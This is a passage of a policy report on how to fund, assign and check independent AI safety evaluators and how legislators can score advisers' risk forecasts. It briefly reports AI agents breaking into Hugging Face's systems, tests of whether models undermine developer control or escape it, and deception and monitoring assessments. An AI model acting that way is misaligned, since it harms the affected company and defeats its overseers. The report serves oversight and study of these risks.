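Every plant in the new system got all the safeguards at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment may have produced most of the effect, or auditors may have become honest only because somebody might repeat their measurements. The higher fee may also have mattered, since an auditor who can't afford to take a measurement has a reason to invent one. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the 473 plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each.

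The answer could differ in another industry, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million from a developer, and a damaging report raises the chance of losing that income by 40 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth $400,000 to the evaluator. Suppose also that a second team re-checks one report in five, always detects a false one, and can take away a licence worth $3 million. The expected penalty is $600,000, so re-checks alone would make an honest report more profitable. If the licence were worth only $1 million, the expected penalty would be $200,000, and the government would also have to stop the developer from choosing its evaluator.

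AI evaluations are harder to re-check than pollution readings. Inspectors can measure soot again with the same kind of instrument, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure biological uplift, and METR got three very different figures for one model by changing how it counted cheating. A second team could at least grade the same answers again or rerun the tests on a saved copy of the model. Assigning evaluators at random is also harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological misuse and a lottery might pick one without the right skills. Gujarat's regulator also had legal power over the plants, whereas most AI evaluators depend on an invitation from the developer.

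### Sponsors and favourable results

Medicine has far more data on paid research, though most of it is not experimental. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Each paper compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. A ratio above 1 in the table means the manufacturer-sponsored studies were more often favourable to the product.

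| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

If 50 in 100 independently sponsored studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies did. The figure for harms comes from too few studies to show whether the two groups differ.

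The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, or a dose that favours its own product, and still run the trial properly. A legislator who checks only whether an evaluator followed good procedure could therefore miss the effect of sponsorship.

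Sponsors were not assigned at random, so companies may also have funded trials of products that already looked promising. An experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) avoids this problem. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk on two scales, and led them to believe, at random, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was larger on the scale that relied more on the expert's judgment.

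Both sides paid their experts, so the effect came from which side the experts thought they were on. An unpaid evaluator who thinks of a developer's staff as colleagues might show some of the same bias. In an uplift study, this bias would probably affect the grading of borderline plans more than the marking of multiple-choice answers. Graders who don't know which plans came from people with access to the model would have less opportunity to favour either side.

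### What disclosure does

Requiring experts to disclose their conflicts of interest is the easiest safeguard, but it can make their advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The advisers paid for high estimates were in two groups, and only one group's estimators were told how their advisers were paid.

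| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the amount that advisers suggested by $4.00. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily, and the gap between advice and estimate grew from $3.35 to $6.02, but the extra $2.67 did not cancel the increase. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while their advisers earned more. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because they felt that the estimators had been fairly warned.

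Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who heard an adviser disclose a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when somebody else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A legislative committee could therefore have its clerk circulate advisers' interests before the hearing.

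Later experiments also found benefits from disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put their clients first.

Readers don't always use disclosures well. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. But the doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as much as weak ones. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found in a trial at a medical journal that showing reviewers the authors' conflicts of interest had no detectable effect on their ratings of manuscripts.

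The coin experiment is a poor model of AI evaluation in some ways. The student advisers had no reputation to protect, while METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names and other researchers can criticise their work. But the estimators knew which way their adviser would exaggerate, and the coins' value eventually became clear. A legislator who learns that a developer gives an evaluator free computing doesn't know how large any bias is or, in some cases, which direction it takes. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it discourages people from acquiring such ties.

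### Who pays AI evaluators

Research on AI has so far measured researchers' ties to industry better than the effects of those ties. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Mohamed Abdalla, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 publications on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, along with 701 authors' CVs. Industry's presence among the authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and a few companies accounted for most of the industry publications. These companies also funded academics through grants and internships. The study didn't compare the conclusions of researchers with and without such ties, so it can't show a bias like the one the Cochrane review found.

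METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. According to its website, it does accept model access and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Donors fund its work, and in 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, announced about $17 million for it. Free tokens probably create less dependence than fees, because they can't be used to pay salaries. But an evaluator whose research requires huge numbers of model runs would still face a large bill if it lost them.

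Donations can't fund every evaluator, and demand for evaluations is growing quickly. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the field needs a viable business model. Commercial firms are also entering the field. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. The table compares four ways of paying for evaluations.

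| Who pays | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|
| The developer under evaluation | The evaluator may lose the contract after an unwelcome finding, and the developer can look for a more lenient one |
| All developers, through a levy and a common pool | No single developer can cut off the money, but the pool's managers can, and developers may lobby together for a smaller levy |
| Government | Officials can cut the budget, replace the leadership or stop publication |
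| Philanthropy | The evaluator may avoid findings that would disappoint its donors, who may have strong views or hold a developer's shares |

The pooled levy is closest to the Gujarat system, but only if developers can't choose their evaluators. If a developer could pick any evaluator and send the bill to the pool, evaluators would still compete to please developers. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate those who pay from those who evaluate. In their scheme, the administrator of a common fund would also choose a second evaluator to review disputed findings and pay for the review from a protected reserve. This is somewhat like the re-checks in Gujarat, except that the second evaluator would review a finding only if somebody objected to it, so a false finding that suited both the first evaluator and the developer might never be reviewed.

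The halt to CAISSI's publications shows that an evaluator that depends on officials can be stopped from publishing. Philanthropy funds much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken such risks seriously. An evaluator could depend less on officials or philanthropists by taking money from several sources with different interests.

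### Access, time and publication

A developer that pays nothing can still shape a finding by controlling what the evaluator sees. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators first had two days on site, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

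The investigation was still useful because it showed how large the attack had been. But an evaluator with six days has to skip checks that one with six months would make. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a developer could gain from withholding information, because "we found no problem" sounds reassuring even when nobody could look properly. They also want evaluators to register a plan before testing, listing the information they need, and want a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes about access.

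Developers also have some say over publication. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. As part of this work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a malicious version of its Claude model could start running outside the company's control, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A company has good reason to block publication of something that would help a thief, but the same power would let it remove the evidence for an embarrassing conclusion.

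*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days. Without a fixed deadline, a company can keep asking for more time and delay a finding until the legislature has voted.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, saying they would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would run pilots. Its rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, among other subjects. The four pilots differ considerably, judging by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement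 with four firms*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six staff for four months, who may publicly explain the limits of their work |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training and help to debug them | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish |
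| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, no payment, and no published results on internal-only models |

The assessors have less access than Altman promised. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

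OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair reply for a first attempt, and no law required OpenAI to give outsiders access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and calls the assessors credible, but points out that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge.

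Transluce has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI will give it access to at least one internal-only model and to the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree, but Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can see the report in advance and ask Transluce to redact non-public information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

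The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for a legislature. Under the testing recommendation, lawmakers would want to know about a model before its release, when Transluce can't tell them what it found. OpenAI's right to approve the embedded staff is harder to assess. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do with outsiders. But a developer could use the same right to reject its toughest critics, so it should give the evaluator a written reason for each refusal.

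Goodfire's pilot has a problem that complete access would not solve. Its researchers will help fix the models they analyse, and people who have helped repair a system may be slow to report that the repair failed. Their work could still make the models safer, but a legislator should treat Goodfire's findings more like a contractor's and look for confirmation from someone who had no part in the repair.

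### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside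 safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

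Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the results of the investigation. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to a safety organisation, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish a critic.

Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but METR is among the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November. His concern about former colleagues is harder to rule out. He wrote in a post, which CNBC quotes, that they were afraid to speak and expected OpenAI to search their personal phones for messages. If they keep quiet, evaluators will learn less from the same formal access, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

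In Apollo's pilot, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can ask to speak to more people, and OpenAI has a process for confirming things they hear informally. The rule protects employees from accidentally breaking confidentiality, but it gives them no way to warn an assessor without OpenAI knowing. A legislature could give employees another way to raise concerns by protecting those who report dangers directly to a regulator.

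### What standards and laws require

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside assessments, covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If the other assessors did the same, a legislator could compare the terms of the pilots directly instead of gathering them from announcements.

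In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, to wait before starting the new job. They propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They consider payment by the developer risky enough that the field should urgently explore alternatives.

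The proposal also grades audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Current practice reaches level 1 at best. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A company can therefore still deceive an honest auditor. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work under the plan but also stricter supervision.

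American states have begun to put some of this into law. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations" to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Applicants must show that they have expertise, independence and documented methods. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require any developer to use these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

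Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, starting in 2028, by auditors who are competent and "financially independent" of frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that would designate these auditors. If developers pay the auditors directly, someone will have to decide whether a large yearly fee is compatible with financial independence.

A law can also increase the pressure on evaluators to be lenient. In Connecticut's pilot programme, companies that pass voluntary checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but also more reason to prefer a lenient evaluator. An Ohio bill would partly address this by letting the state revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence.

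According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, neither the California law nor the Illinois law assigns evaluators to developers at random or has a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. A legislature that adopted the testing recommendation could add both. It could keep a list of evaluators qualified to test for biological misuse, pick one at random for each new model, and pay another to repeat part of the work on a randomly chosen one in five models. If the repeat tests always exposed a false report, an evaluator that filed one false report a year would have about a 49% chance of being caught within three years.

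## Whether advisers' forecasts can be checked in time

A second team can repeat an evaluator's tests within weeks, but nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, which may be after the legislature has to vote. Legislators can still get some evidence of an adviser's accuracy before the vote if the adviser has made other forecasts that have already come due, or will answer questions to which somebody already knows the answers. In either case, the adviser's answers must be in a form that other people can score.

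### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a defined event, a date, a probability and someone to judge whether the event happened. For example, an adviser who says only that uplift will grow within two years has given a date, but hasn't defined what counts as growth, given a probability or said who will judge the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains some better examples. The institute asked a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The deaths in an accident can be counted, though people may still disagree about whether AI caused it.

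Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on small details of the question's wording. The institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who correctly expected the government to step in that month would still have got the question wrong.

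If an event is hard to define, a panel can act as the judge. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, settles its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. But forecasters then have to predict what other people will believe rather than what will happen. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute framed a question of this kind wrongly and later revised its report. Even experienced question writers can't always make a question work, and the organisers of the tournament in *FutureEval Spring Results* annulled 30 of their 327 questions.

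### Why one question cannot rank two advisers

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score a forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
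|---|---|---|
| Carla: 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Dan: 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Carla scores better if the event happens, and Dan scores better if it doesn't, so we can learn little from one outcome about who judged the evidence better. If the true chance was 0.7, Dan's forecast was closer, but Carla will still beat him 70% of the time. Dan does better only on average, with an expected score of 0.22 to her 0.25 (lower is better). After ten independent questions like this one, he would be ahead only about 62% of the time. He would need more than 200 questions to be ahead 95% of the time.

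Forecasting tournaments have the same difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals scored slightly higher, but scores varied so much from question to question that the gap could easily have been luck.

A count of hits is even less informative. The yearly State of AI Report, an investor's survey of the field, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. Readers can't tell from this count whether the missed predictions were long shots or near-certainties. Comparing advisers also requires that they answer the same questions, since anyone can get an excellent score by forecasting only things that are almost sure to happen.

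### Calibration and Cooke's method

An adviser is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but calibration alone doesn't make their advice useful. If a quarter of new models turned out to be dangerous, an adviser who gave every model a 25% chance of being dangerous would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help a regulator decide which to hold back.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that takes both qualities into account and lets an analyst score experts before anyone knows the answer to the question that matters.

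1. The analyst writes questions from the experts' field to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not.
2. For each of these, and for the real question, every expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration on the known answers and how narrow the ranges were.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, drops experts whose calibration is too poor, and combines the remaining forecasts on the real question.

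A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of 20 known answers. An expert whose ranges contain only 9 would get almost no weight, however eminent. Suppose the two remaining experts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and expect uplifts of 12 and 4 percentage points respectively. Their combined estimate would be 10.4 points, compared with 8 for a plain average.

Willy Aspinall, a British volcanologist, used the method to advise the authorities on Montserrat during the island's eruptions in the 1990s. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that the method outperformed a plain average in most of 33 studies, even on questions with known answers that they had not used to set the weights.

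The known-answer questions have to resemble the real one. Facts about viruses would be a poor test of someone's ability to predict what novices will manage with a chatbot. Unpublished test results would be much better, and government evaluators may have some. The US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. If any of them measured biological uplift, an official there could ask advisers to predict the results and then give a legislature only the advisers' scores. This would take an afternoon instead of two years. Advisers who had worked on those tests could not take part, and a good score on past models would not show that someone could foresee a sudden jump in the next one.

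### The record of forecasts about AI

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics made forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI. Three of those were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the fourth was about a mathematics competition for school students.

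| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

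Both groups therefore expected much slower progress than occurred, but they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the rule that extended the trend. A legislator could ask any adviser what forecast they would get by extending the current trend, and why their own forecast differs.

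The institute's panel has since made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress (Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). A reader pointed out below the post that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The forecast was still wrong, but the difference between 14% and 33% was only about three problems.

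The panel's forecasts of time horizons followed a similar pattern. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the record at the time was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Some panelists had probably answered before they could see that figure.

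Another group of forecasters mostly erred in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research itself during 2027. Early the next year, the project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the numerical ones was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

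The grade depends on choices the graders made after they knew the results. A plain average of the 15 predictions would have put the pace at 75% of what was predicted. The project preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would have dominated the result. METR's time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on the calculation, because the graph the project originally published contained an error.

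A later update by the same group, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. But it also dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the higher grade doesn't necessarily mean progress caught up.

The hardest prediction to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research, because nobody measures it independently. One of the scenario's writers explained in a comment published by Second Thoughts that the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario, which made later progress look slow. The project released its calculations and reported its misses, so none of this suggests bad faith, but an outside judge with a fixed scoring rule would have left less to argue about.

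| Forecasters | Result | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, four AI questions | Superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6% | The institute, which ran the tournament |
| Expert panel, programming test | Forecast 14% for 2026, and a model soon reached 33% | The institute, which runs the panel |
| Expert panel, time horizon | Forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours by May | METR measured it, and the institute made the comparison |
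| "AI 2027" | About 65% of the forecast pace, later put at 70–90% | The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecasts |

A legislator therefore can't just adjust every AI forecast upwards. The same people can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. According to the AI Futures Project, however, they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

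These records mostly cover benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to look up. None covers biological uplift, so they give a legislator only weak evidence about an adviser who forecasts it.

Legislators can now get a second forecast cheaply from an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems probably match superforecasters on the institute's own test. An adviser whose forecast is far from an AI system's may well be right, but should be able to explain the difference.

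### Why quiet years say little about rare disasters

Scores become much less useful when the event is a rare disaster. Suppose one adviser thinks that the risk of an AI disaster is 1% a year and another thinks it is 10%. A year without a disaster has a probability of 0.99 if the lower figure is right and 0.90 if the higher one is. After n such years, the evidence favours 1% over 10% by a factor of

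(0.99/0.90)ⁿ = 1.1ⁿ.

| Years without a disaster | How strongly the evidence favours 1% over 10% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 24 | 9.8 to 1 |

Suppose one adviser puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 10% and another puts it at 1%. It would take about 24 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the second adviser by ten to one. Telling a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% in the same way would take about 250 years. A single disaster would immediately favour the 10% adviser by ten to one, enough to cancel 24 years without one, but the legislature would have wanted the warning much earlier.

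The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. Models change so quickly that a quiet 2026 may be weak evidence about the risk in 2030, so evidence builds up even more slowly than the table suggests.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, concluded in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considers three ways a forecaster might justify such a probability.

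Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar past events to count, unlike car insurers. They also have no reliable theory of technology and politics to calculate from, whereas astronomers have one for estimating the risk from large asteroids. They have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the results are guesses. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' median of 3%.

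Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't validate these numbers, because scoring rules hardly penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. If the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, this worsens their expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. If the events' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster was better, even though the second might have overstated some risks ten-thousandfold.

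They also argue that a democratic government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do. A forecaster's record of often being right is not much of a reason if the forecaster can't explain the forecast, and someone who wants to publish an open model could fairly ask for more.

This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but a weaker guide to what a legislature should do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies shouldn't also work if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is another forecast that nobody can score.

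The scored results have also weakened one of their side points, that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on the tournament's questions about AI progress.

### Forecasts that can stand in for a disaster

Defenders of forecasting mostly accept that nobody can score a probability of extinction, and they propose scoring something else. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends using probabilities in policy debates. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and disclosed this. Probabilities at least let others track who has been right about AI progress so far.

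One way to make advisers' forecasts checkable in time is to have them forecast nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and Narayanan is one of the researchers behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding report. But they warn that a milestone can be easy to check and still mean little. In 2024 Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, as defined by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these exams revealed little even about whether AI would replace workers. A better indicator measures harm or its immediate causes, such as losses from cybercrime, which the panel also forecast and the FBI reports every year.

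Forecasters can also say what they expect under different conditions. The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly (Forecasting Research Institute). Even a legislator who trusts neither figure learns that the experts' fear depends heavily on the pace of progress, which people can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also includes forecasts of benefits in the rapid scenario, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy, so a legislator who asked only about catastrophes would miss the possible benefits.

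Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about what a policy would do, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses. Suppose an adviser gives a 3% chance of an AI-assisted attack by 2030 if the legislature requires tests and 2% if it doesn't. The tests could still reduce the danger, since the first figure may be higher because legislatures are more likely to require tests when models look dangerous. Only one of the two forecasts can ever be compared with an outcome, because the legislature will either require the tests or not.

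Opponents can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most.

A committee could ask its own advisers to say in advance how a study's results would change their estimates, and then check whether their answers are consistent with their current estimates. Suppose an adviser puts the probability of a danger at 20% and thinks next year's uplift study has a 50% chance of finding a large effect. She might raise her estimate to 30% if it does and lower it to 10% if it doesn't, which is consistent because the two average 20%. If she would raise it to 30% for a large effect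 but otherwise keep it at 20%, the average is 25%, so her current estimate should already be 25%.

Agreement of this kind does not guarantee that people's views will converge. Narayanan and Kapoor note that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to views about the world that go well beyond AI.

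### Whether forecasting skill carries over to disasters

Checking advisers' short-term forecasts would be much more useful if people who forecast nearer events well also judged disasters well. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks. It found correlations close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

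Forecasting skill may still carry over, but nobody can test that directly until some of the disasters happen or fail to happen. A legislator can't use the scores to choose between the worried and the unworried, since both groups include accurate forecasters. There were also only 38 questions, and many concerned unlikely events that predictably did not occur. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, which will allow a better test over eight years.

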